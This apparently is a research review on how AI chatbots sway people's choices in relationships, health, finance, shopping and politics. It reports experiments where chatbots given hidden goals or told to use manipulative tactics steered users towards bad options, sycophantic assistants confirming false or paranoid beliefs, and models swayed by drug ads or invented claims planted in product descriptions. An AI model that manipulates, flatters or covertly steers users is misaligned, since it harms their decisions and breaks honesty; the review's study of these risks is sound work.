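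If the trend is real, it is evidence against habituation, which could stop small influences from accumulating. Users would give each new piece of advice slightly more weight than the last, at least in the first week. A biased assistant would then influence a regular user more than it would the one-off users in most experiments. But none of these chatbots was instructed to favour anything, so the five-day increase was in reliance on their advice rather than the effect of any bias.

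The results on personalisation differ from those of the UK trial. On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were clearly less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But people resisted the advice of the chatbot with a memory almost as much, even though it had nothing to remember on the first day. The wording of the instructions is a more likely cause, since both personalised versions were instructed to tailor their replies. Akbulut and colleagues also measured how willing people felt that day, while the UK trial measured what people said weeks later that they had done.

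After five days, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In two of the groups, comfort with asking other people had fallen since the start. In the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Because people were randomly assigned, that difference between groups is more credible than the fall itself. The researchers' explanation is that a chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a friend, and so replaces one more easily, than a chatbot working from a file, which feels like a machine. Losing the habit of asking friends could matter a good deal for someone whose assistant always agrees with them, because a friend is often the person who would object.

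### Members of the public with medical problems

Medical decisions have better and worse answers, so researchers can test whether an assistant helps. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of a patient's symptoms. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

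When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in no more than about a third of cases. The group without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, roughly the difference between 33% and 47%. The groups did not detectably differ in choosing the right level of care, and about 43% of all answers were right.

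Two problems kept people from benefiting from the chatbots' knowledge. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the information never came up. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but usually alongside wrong suggestions, and people often failed to pick the right one.

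Some errors came from the models alone. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

This study found no sign that the chatbots steered people's judgments. People in every group, including those without an assigned chatbot, underestimated how urgent the cases were, so the tendency did not start with the AI. People who used GPT-4o or Llama 3 judged the cases slightly more urgent than the comparison group did, though the difference could be chance. Participants were imagining someone else's symptoms, and a person in pain might describe their own more fully.

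OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for medical questions, in January 2026. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* summarises an experiment in which the system rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. If the same happened in ordinary use, the system would consistently push people towards waiting for care, even without a sponsor influencing its advice.

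Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test worked like an exam. The model had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions, whereas a real user can write freely and answer follow-up questions. Neither side tested members of the public, and Bean's experiment suggests that the user's part in the conversation matters at least as much as the model's.

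### When the assistant asks the questions

An assistant can ask about important symptoms that people leave out. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this at Google with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who described their own symptoms. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most assistants do, and the other four interviewed the user before settling on a list of likely causes.

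All four interviewers were more accurate than the version that let the user lead. About three-quarters of the time, their lists of five possible diagnoses included the one the user later reported receiving from a health professional. Accuracy was similar whether the chatbot used the standard questions that medical students learn or chose its own. Doctors also read the conversations of 517 users and wrote their own lists, and the AI's lists were more accurate (odds ratio 2.56).

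The doctors could not examine anyone or ask their own questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a visit to the doctor, though many people with a symptom at 11 at night don't have that option. The study also covers only the diagnosis, not what people do with it. Bean and colleagues found that people often ignored a correct suggestion, so a better list of suggestions may not lead to better decisions. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a trial in China that aims to test that step by comparing laypeople's first guesses with their decisions after using either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine.

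The benefits could be much larger than the harm from a modest bias. Suppose an assistant that asks good questions raised the share of people who choose the right level of care from 43% to 53%. Among a million people with worrying symptoms, 100,000 more would choose correctly. If the assistant also tended to reassure people, and this led 2% of the million to a worse choice, the net gain would still be 80,000 good choices. Apart from the 43%, these figures are invented. This calculation also counts all mistakes equally, although someone who lies down in a dark room with a brain haemorrhage loses far more than someone who makes an unnecessary trip to a clinic.

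Even this rough calculation is impossible for relationship advice, because all three experiments that covered it compared one AI conversation with another. None shows whether people did better or worse than they would have by asking a friend or keeping the problem to themselves. A flattering assistant may be worse than a frank one but still better than a friend who encourages someone to send an angry message.

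## Experiments that compare topics within one design

In experiments so far, chatbots have moved political opinions by about ten points, choices between index funds by 29 and choices of sponsored books by 39. The figure for books is about four times the figure for political opinions, but the experiments measured different things, and much of the gap could come from how researchers set them up.

The political figure is an average movement on a 100-point scale, while the other two are differences in the share of people who chose an option. Converting one into the other requires knowing where people started. If opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moves up ten points, 10% of people cross the midpoint. If everyone starts at 45, all of them cross it, and if everyone starts at 20 or 80, nobody does.

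The choice of control group can nearly double the measured effect. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the gap was 29 points compared with investors who had no advice, but 53 points between the two groups whose chatbots promoted opposite funds.

The stakes also differ. The fund investors earned more if they chose well, as the University of Bayreuth (2026) points out. The choice between two Murakami novels was hypothetical, and someone who changes their mind about housing policy in a survey loses nothing.

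A fair comparison would use the same model, instructions and outcome for every topic. Three studies come closest to this.

### Policy, finance and health at Google DeepMind

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* is the largest of these studies. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with a total of 10,101 participants, covering each combination of three topics and three countries (the UK, the US and India). For policy, participants considered a proposal for their own country, such as a reform of India's farm subsidies. For finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. For health, they chose between two invented supplements. For example, one sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects.

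Participants marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, and marked their position again. The model had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one version, it had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. A control group read a set of cards instead of talking to the model.

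Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of success. The first was changing sides, when someone who started out against the promoted side crossed the midpoint of the scale. The second was strengthening a view, when someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below come from the study's participant counts, and the odds ratios compare the chatbot told to manipulate with the cards.

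| Outcome and topic | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Changed sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Strengthened view: finance | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Strengthened view: policy | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Strengthened view: health | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |

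The chatbots' advantage over the cards was largest in finance, smaller in policy and smallest in health. In health, the chatbot with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views.

But the cards, which were also one-sided, were much more persuasive on some topics than on others. In finance, three cards praised the promoted fund and three criticised its rival, in the style of stock analysts. In health, the cards looked like reviews from a focus group, including one from someone who was "out cold in 15 minutes". Counting both kinds of success, the chatbot told to manipulate succeeded with 56% of people in finance, 53% in policy and 57% in health, compared with 25%, 40% and 52% for the cards.

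The manipulative chatbot therefore did about equally well on all three topics, and the topics rank differently almost entirely because the cards' results varied. A few invented reviews changed people's preferences about supplements almost as often as a conversation did, so those preferences were not especially hard to change, and the odds ratios are a poor guide to how easily people can be influenced on each topic. No group received neutral information or no information, so some people in every group may have changed their minds without being influenced.

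Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation helped in finance because people could ask about technical details. The scale may also have contributed. A person can rate a policy at 90 without giving anything up, but putting 90% of their money into one fund means abandoning a mix that many investors consider prudent. A few cards may not persuade someone to do that.

The weak result in health may be due more to the model than to the participants. In health, people found the version with only a hidden goal repetitive and rated its helpfulness 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The researchers suspect that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health made its conversations duller. A model with weaker safeguards might persuade more people. The topics may also have attracted different kinds of people, because participants were randomly assigned only within each topic.

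### What people did, and which tactics worked

After the conversation, participants could act on their views in two ways. One cost them nothing and the other involved a bonus payment.

| Topic | Free action | Cards | Chatbot told to manipulate | Action with the bonus | Cards | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Sign a petition | 34% | 40% | Donate some of it | 12% | 15% |
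| Finance | Consult a financial adviser | 17% | 20% | Invest some of it | 52% | 62% |
| Health | Consult a health adviser | 20% | 21% | Trade some of it for a supplement | 10% | 11% |

Only the differences for the petition and the investment were statistically significant. Policy therefore ranked first for free actions and finance for actions involving money, a less consistent ranking than the one for beliefs.

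The actions are also poorly matched. Signing a petition helps the promoted side, while talking to a professional adviser might expose the chatbot's bad advice. Donated money was gone, but invested money could double, stay the same or lose half its value, so investing was a reasonable gamble whatever the chatbot had said. People invested the bonus in whichever mix of funds they had chosen, so a higher rate may reflect greater confidence in the plan and not obedience to the chatbot. (The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, as participants learned at the end.)

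Manipulative tactics did not reliably make the model more successful. An AI judge found them in 30.3% of replies from the policy chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the one given only a hidden goal, but the two were about equally persuasive. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news.

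These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. The AI judge was right on about 95% of the examples that experts had labelled as clear, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set of subtler examples. In health, telling the model to manipulate did raise the share of people who changed sides, from 41% to 55%, but nobody counted the tactics in those conversations. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether people change their minds.

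The results also varied by country. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their views less often than British and American ones, but were more willing to sign, pay or consult someone. This comparison pools the chatbot groups with the card groups, so the difference may reflect a general willingness to take part rather than a response to AI. Still, these differences are a reason to doubt that the same ranking of topics holds in every country.

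### A hidden aim in shopping and personal problems

Neither fund in the DeepMind study was clearly the wrong choice, nor was any of the supplements. A person the chatbot moved from the risky fund to the steady one may have been better off. An experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, published in PNAS in September 2026, deliberately included bad options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three bad ones. The bad purchases included a product that did not exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. The bad responses to a personal problem were avoidance, venting without reflection and self-blame.

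Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three advisers: a neutral one, one with a hidden aim of promoting a bad option, and one with the same aim plus a list of established influence tactics. The researchers assigned people to topics at random, so the comparison between topics is cleaner than DeepMind's in that respect.

The advisers with a hidden aim shifted preferences towards the bad option by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and up to 20 for emotional problems. The difference between topics is much smaller in odds ratios. Without the list of tactics, the adviser multiplied the odds of preferring the bad option by 5.2 for purchases and 5.5 for emotional problems. With the list, it multiplied them by 8.0 and 5.7.

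Both measures can be right because the same odds ratio produces different percentage-point increases depending on how many people would prefer the bad option anyway. If 5% would, an odds ratio of 5.5 raises the share to 22%, an increase of 17 points. If 20% would, the same ratio raises it to 58%, an increase of 38 points. A larger percentage-point increase for purchases may therefore reflect how many people were already tempted by the bad option rather than a more persuasive adviser. With about 39 people for each combination of topic and adviser, the experiment is too small to establish a modest difference between topics.

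The list of tactics gave the adviser no clear overall advantage, which fits the DeepMind finding. A hidden goal was enough.

Most people still considered the advisers helpful. For purchases, 86.8% and 78.9% said so about the two advisers with a hidden aim, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. For emotional problems, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%. The smallest of these four gaps was 0.7 percentage points, so in that case bad advice barely changed how many people found the adviser helpful. This supports the salience part of the claim about everyday advice, since people who find an adviser helpful have little reason to look for another. It does not prove that they noticed nothing, because someone can find an adviser helpful and still suspect it of favouring one option.

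All of the choices were hypothetical. Participants read a request written for an imaginary user and chose on that person's behalf, so they did not have to pay for the tracker or face the friend. They also lacked the knowledge that people have of their own lives, which could protect them from bad advice. Someone who has seen a friendship end after an angry outburst may be harder to persuade that venting is a good idea. But someone upset in the middle of a real quarrel may want to hear that it is. The experiment also excluded people with a current mental or physical illness, who might be more vulnerable than the participants.

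### A month of emotional or political conversations

The two studies above measured people straight after a conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about emotional and personal matters or about UK policy debates. They also varied whether the AI could remember earlier conversations and how warm and friendly it was, which they controlled by adjusting the internal activity of the model, Llama 3.1.

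At the end of the month, people in the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health than those in the political group. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (margin of error 0.01 to 0.11) on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The groups did not detectably differ in loneliness or social connection.

A drop of 0.06 standard deviations in emotional health would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 48th percentile, which the person would be unlikely to notice. But a small shift in an average can add many cases at the extreme, as Rose argued about disease. Suppose that the worst-off 10% of people need professional help and that everyone's emotional health falls by this amount. If emotional health follows a bell curve, the share who need help rises to about 11.1%. Among a million users, that is about 11,000 more people, with a margin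 of error from about 2,000 to 21,000.

That calculation assumes that the emotional conversations caused harm, which the experiment does not establish. The political group may have benefited instead. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one conversation with the AI that month. The emotional group ended the month with about the same emotional health as those people, while the political group was better off. This would mean the emotional conversations did no harm, but people could have spent the time on something that did them more good. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation study. A month of talking about problems may also make people report more of them on a questionnaire.

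The same result can therefore support a warning about effects on millions of users or a reassurance that daily emotional conversations with AI do very little. A randomly assigned group that did not use AI would help decide between these interpretations.

In either case, the experiment compares conversation topics, not steering with persuasion. The researchers did not test whether the AI could sell a product or win a vote, so the 0.06 difference is not evidence that biased relationship advice does more harm than political campaigning by AI.

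The results on reliance are larger and bear more directly on repeated influence. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week whether they acted on the AI's advice, used its information or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. On a 100-point scale, reliance was 8.6 points higher in the emotional group. Some of this gap is to be expected, because policy debates give people less to act on. But the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, although the topics had not changed. The five-day study of relationship advice found a similar rise but had no comparison group that discussed something else.

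People in the emotional group came to rely on the AI more, even though they rated it an average of 4.3 points less helpful than the political group did. They liked it more at first, but most of that difference faded. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who became sadder each week about the conversations ending while finding the AI less likeable or engaging. About 23% of all participants fitted this pattern, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people assigned to emotional instead of political conversations, roughly one more person fitted it. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it is unclear whether the pattern would continue in ordinary use.

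As in the five-day study, nobody had instructed the AI to favour a particular product or decision, so the growing reliance does not show whether biased advice would gain influence over time.

### Susceptibility is one factor among several

Financial choices moved most in both studies in which a chatbot had a hidden aim, at least in percentage points. This only weakly supports the claim that people are easier to steer in everyday decisions than in politics. In the DeepMind study, the only one of the three to test political persuasion, the effect for policy fell between those for finance and health. An average for "everyday advice" would therefore hide a difference between finance and health that is larger than the gap between either topic and policy. Familiarity with the options, the quality of other information and the model's own safeguards probably matter more than whether a topic is political.

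Even a reliable ranking of topics by how often AI changes people's choices would not determine the total harm, which also depends on how much people lose from each changed choice. In the DeepMind study, the manipulative chatbot raised the share of people who changed sides by 30 points in finance, 18 in policy and 9 in health, compared with the cards. If those differences carried over to real decisions, the average loss from a changed choice would need to be 3.4 times as large in health as in finance, and 1.7 times as large in policy, for a conversation to do the same expected harm. Losses vary far more than that within a single topic, from a slightly worse sleep tablet to a missed cancer.

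The order could reverse again depending on how often people ask about each topic and how much of the advice includes steering. Experiments can't measure either, because researchers decide how many conversations take place and what instructions the chatbot gets.

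## Conversation records and audits of AI assistants in use

AI companies can use their own conversation records to count how often people ask for each kind of advice. Outside researchers rarely have those records, so they mostly run audits, in which they send a model scripted questions and look for patterns in its answers.

### How often people ask for advice

In 2025, OpenAI published the most detailed count of ChatGPT messages by topic. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the company's researchers classified 1.58 million messages that adults sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and July 2025. Practical guidance was the largest category, at 29% of messages, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That category includes tutoring and how-to questions, so the share of personal advice is much smaller.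 Questions about products to buy made up 2.1%. More than 5% of messages concern health, according to The Decoder's *Over five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health*, which draws on a later OpenAI report.

ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that volume, the shares come to roughly 125 million messages a day about health and 53 million about products. If people send four messages for each purchase (an invented figure), they consult ChatGPT about nearly 5 billion purchases a year. The earlier assumption of 5 billion pieces of everyday advice of every kind was therefore probably too low, especially as ChatGPT now has more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

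Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts conversations instead of messages. It covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. That share includes questions such as whether to see a doctor about a rash, but not purely factual ones such as what causes a rash.

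| Topic | Share of guidance conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% | 1.6% |
| Career | 26% | 1.5% |
| Relationships | 12% | 0.7% |
| Personal finance | 11% | 0.6% |

Independent researchers have found higher shares among the people they recruited. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 10.1% of participants' conversations were about health, 9.4% about finance and 5.7% about mental health. Participants also turned to more sensitive topics over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, describes a shift from early use for writing and technical help to practical guidance and information by 2025.

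OpenAI's own data also show that work-related messages made up a steadily smaller share of consumer use between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The number of decisions per person in the earlier formula is therefore rising along with the number of people.

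Political use is much harder to count. OpenAI's 24 topic categories do not include politics, so a question about a ballot measure is counted as general information-seeking, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* groups politics with history. A survey of 2,499 people in the UK about the 2024 general election gives a rough idea of political use. The survey, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, found that about 13% of eligible voters, and 32% of chatbot users, had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote.

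That is a lot of people, but most of them probably asked a few questions in the weeks before one election. People buy things and worry about their health all year, so exposure to everyday advice is almost certainly greater. The available figures don't show whether it is five times or a hundred times as great.

Some people who ask AI for advice have no good alternative. In late 2025, people in parts of the US more than 30 minutes' drive from a hospital sent ChatGPT over 580,000 messages a week about healthcare, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. Anthropic found that some users turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. Slightly slanted advice may still be much better than none for these people, but they are also the least likely to get a second opinion.

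### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

Topic counts show exposure to advice, not whether anything is wrong with it. The largest attempt to look for trouble in real conversations is the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, the company that makes it. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, one Claude model discarded the irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential distortion:

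- *Reality distortion*: the assistant could leave someone with false beliefs. In one severe pattern, users described technical glitches and chance encounters as signs of a plot against them, and the assistant confirmed it.
- *Value judgment distortion*: the user hands moral judgments to the assistant. Some people asked again and again whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted the verdict.
- *Action distortion*: the assistant takes over decisions or words that should express the user's own values. In some conversations it wrote every message of a courtship and specified how many hours to wait before sending the next.

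Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. Distortion was more common in these conversations, though vulnerability does not itself count as distortion.

The combined rate of moderate and severe cases varied widely by topic. It was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in both health and "society and culture", and below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The 8% rate supports the concern about everyday advice, but the rate for society and culture, the category closest to politics, was no lower than the rate for health.

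Sycophancy was the usual cause of reality distortion. The assistant agreed with what users already suspected, or gave confident answers about things it could not know, such as what an ex-partner was thinking, but it seldom invented anything. Most users wanted this agreement and built on it. In Anthropic's 2026 data, sycophancy was also concentrated in conversations about relationships. It appeared in 9% of all guidance conversations but 25% of those about relationships. On these figures, relationships account for an eighth of guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones.

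Claude was twice as likely to flatter people who had objected to its first answer, and people objected most often in conversations about relationships. Anthropic trained newer models on invented conversations of this kind. Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as its predecessor in relationship conversations, though other changes to the model may have contributed.

Sharma and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. The proportion was also above average when the user had clearly adopted a false belief, but well below average when the conversation contained signs that a distorted action or value judgment had followed, often because the user expressed regret.

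These ratings from real use fit the experiments on quarrels, in which people preferred flattering replies. They are weaker evidence in one respect, because few people rate conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. They still suggest that users give low ratings to harmful conversations only when they recognise the harm, and otherwise tend to rate them highly.

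Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would pass the users' preference on to the assistant. They used a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. Companies can therefore avoid amplifying the users' preference, but this model did not correct it.

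### From 0.076% to 76,000 conversations a day

To show what a rare problem means at scale, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

*100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000*

The multiplication assumes that other assistants have the same rate as Claude. ChatGPT's rate might be higher because its users do less programming, which accounted for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the OpenAI study. If none of the severe cases on Claude came from software conversations, the rate in the remaining 60% would be about 0.127%. Applying that rate to ChatGPT's mix of topics would give a total of about 120,000. A less agreeable model would lower that total.

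Small grading errors can also greatly distort the count of a rare event. The grading model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, which is good but still allows confusion between "moderate" and "severe". If it wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for 50,000 of the 76,000. The first filter erred in the other direction, missing about a tenth of the conversations that deserved attention.

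Even if the figure of 76,000 is accurate, it counts conversations rather than people harmed, and one person with a delusion may have dozens of such conversations. More importantly, the grade measures a conversation's potential for harm, not whether harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. That power could lead to harm, depending on how the doctor uses it.

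The researchers also looked for signs that this potential had been realized. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the assistant's words in a way that did not reflect their values. Many of these users had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 such conversations daily, respectively.

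The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot. That is likely true for regret, but the figure for false beliefs could also overestimate what Claude caused, since someone who thanks the assistant for confirming a conspiracy theory may have already believed it. A transcript can't show what the person would have believed without the conversation.

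Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the same topics. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the change came from the models, the users, or only the kind of user who leaves a rating.

### Audits of product recommendations

An audit avoids some of these difficulties because it involves no users. Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, change one detail, and see how that affects the answer.

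Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models lists of ten skincare products. One product came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine came from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

A slightly better rating or price was enough to offset this preference. An invented brand won half the time against the real one if its rating was 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. Across all trials, differences in price, ratings and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in how the models ranked products, and brand explained 1.2%. Models differed, though, and with the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

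A buyer who gets the famous cream instead of an identical unknown one loses nothing, and it is reasonable to trust a name with a track record. The harm falls first on new companies, and later on buyers if competition weakens. However, Zac and Gal's shoppers paid more with ordinary chatbots, perhaps because those chatbots chose which products to mention, while Chu and Hou's models were given a complete list. Brand bias probably matters most when an assistant chooses which products to include.

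Chu and Hou also found that sellers can steer a model without paying its operator. They kept the products identical but added evidence-style claims, such as an invented clinical trial, to an unknown brand's description. The model then chose that brand over the famous one 73.3% of the time, an effect equal to raising its rating by 0.17 stars. In the lists of ten, the famous brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8% when one unknown brand made such claims, but only to 93.8% when all nine did. Each seller therefore has a reason to exaggerate, although almost none of them gain when they all do it.

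### Drug advertisements and familiar medicines

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai that tested a more direct commercial influence. The researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases, with or without a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In a subset of written answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement.

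The effect varied widely between companies. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), a French account of the same study, it exceeded 20 percentage points for Google's three models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect, so the influence is evidently avoidable.

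The advertisements mostly shifted choices among drugs that were all suitable for the patient. They did not clearly increase recommendations of poor treatments or unproven supplements. As with the sponsored e-books, a large shift may therefore have made little difference to patients, unless the advertised drug was more expensive or had worse side effects for them. The shift would also be very hard to notice, because a doctor who checked the answer would find nothing wrong with it.

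The researchers put the advertisement in the text that the model read. OpenAI says it generates ChatGPT's answers independently of the advertisements shown below them, and a model that never reads an advertisement can't respond to it in this way. The result applies more directly to assistants that read promotional pages when they search the web.

Models can favour certain drugs without any advertisement. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports on a study in which five models strongly preferred familiar products to others with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and, in a simulation, substantially raised the cost of treatment. The loss here is easier to identify than in the advertising study because the patient or insurer pays more for the same substance.

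None of this shows that a company has made its assistant favour its own products. Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, searched for evidence that health chatbots favour their owners' clinics, pharmacies or partners and found no study that established it. One comparison found chatbot answers less commercially biased than an internet search. The researchers did find such behaviour elsewhere, including in an audit where models replaced the service provider a user had requested with another.

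### Political slant, and whether the leans add up

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had 10,007 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. People rated the answers as more neutral when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral.

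The study measured how slanted the answers looked to readers, who may see a slant in an accurate answer or miss one in an answer that leaves something out. It did not test whether the answers changed anyone's opinion, and the companies have since replaced the models. But if the readers are right, most assistants lean the same way, and elections lose some of the protection that a more varied set of assistants would give them.

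In the audits, models from different companies tend to favour famous brands, agree with the user and, at least as Americans see it, lean left. Because the models share these tendencies, the effects would not cancel out. Their response to advertising is less uniform. The direction of the effect depends on who is advertising, and some models barely respond.

Steering can be consistent in direction and still have a small effect. The models Chu and Hou tested switched from the famous brand to another for a tiny difference in rating, and products in a real shop nearly always differ. Westwood and colleagues asked about contested political issues, which make up an unknown and probably small share of what people ask AI assistants.

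### Assistants that act for the user

An assistant's brand preferences would have more effect if it also placed the order. Despite the 38.8-point shift in the e-book experiment, many readers ignored the chatbot's advice. When an agent buys on its own, the buyer no longer compares the options or chooses between them, so a bias in what the agent recommends becomes an equal bias in what people buy.

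By 2026, consumer health assistants could connect a conversation to booking an appointment, renewing a prescription or ordering from a pharmacy, according to Wójcik and colleagues. They describe two chatbots that both advise a patient to see a doctor, but only one also offers a partly completed booking at an affiliated clinic. The patient has to search separately for any other clinic. An audit that compared only the text would find no difference between the two chatbots.

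The booking acts as a default. It may also be good for patients, some of whom would otherwise never make the appointment. There are no published figures on how often assistants complete purchases for people, or how often the result differs from what those people would have chosen.

### Why the records stop before the decision

People usually leave the chat before they decide. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched a database of real conversations and found 67 in which someone wanted help buying or booking something, most often a place to stay. The assistant suggested options in 52 of them. The user wrote again about the same purchase in only 18, and no conversation showed that the user had bought anything or given up the idea.

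The sample was small and unrepresentative, an AI did the coding, and Tannenbaum works for a company that helps brands appear in AI answers. But the central finding does not depend on precise coding. Someone who books a hotel on another website has no reason to return and report it.

Surveys fill this gap only partly. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026 in which 57.5% of US adults who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. This does not mean that 57.5% of recommendations succeed. If each shopping conversation has a chance *q* of leading to a purchase, and someone has *m* of them, then:

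*chance of at least one purchase = 1 − (1 − q)^m*

If each conversation has a 1.7% chance of producing the effect, 57.5% of people would experience it at least once in 50 conversations. With ten conversations, the chance would have to be about 8.2% per conversation to reach 57.5%. Almost the same share of people also said that a chatbot had talked them out of buying something.

Measuring influence requires a control group and a record of the later decision. A trial at a hospital in China, covering more than 10,000 visits, had both. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, then linked the chat logs to medical records.

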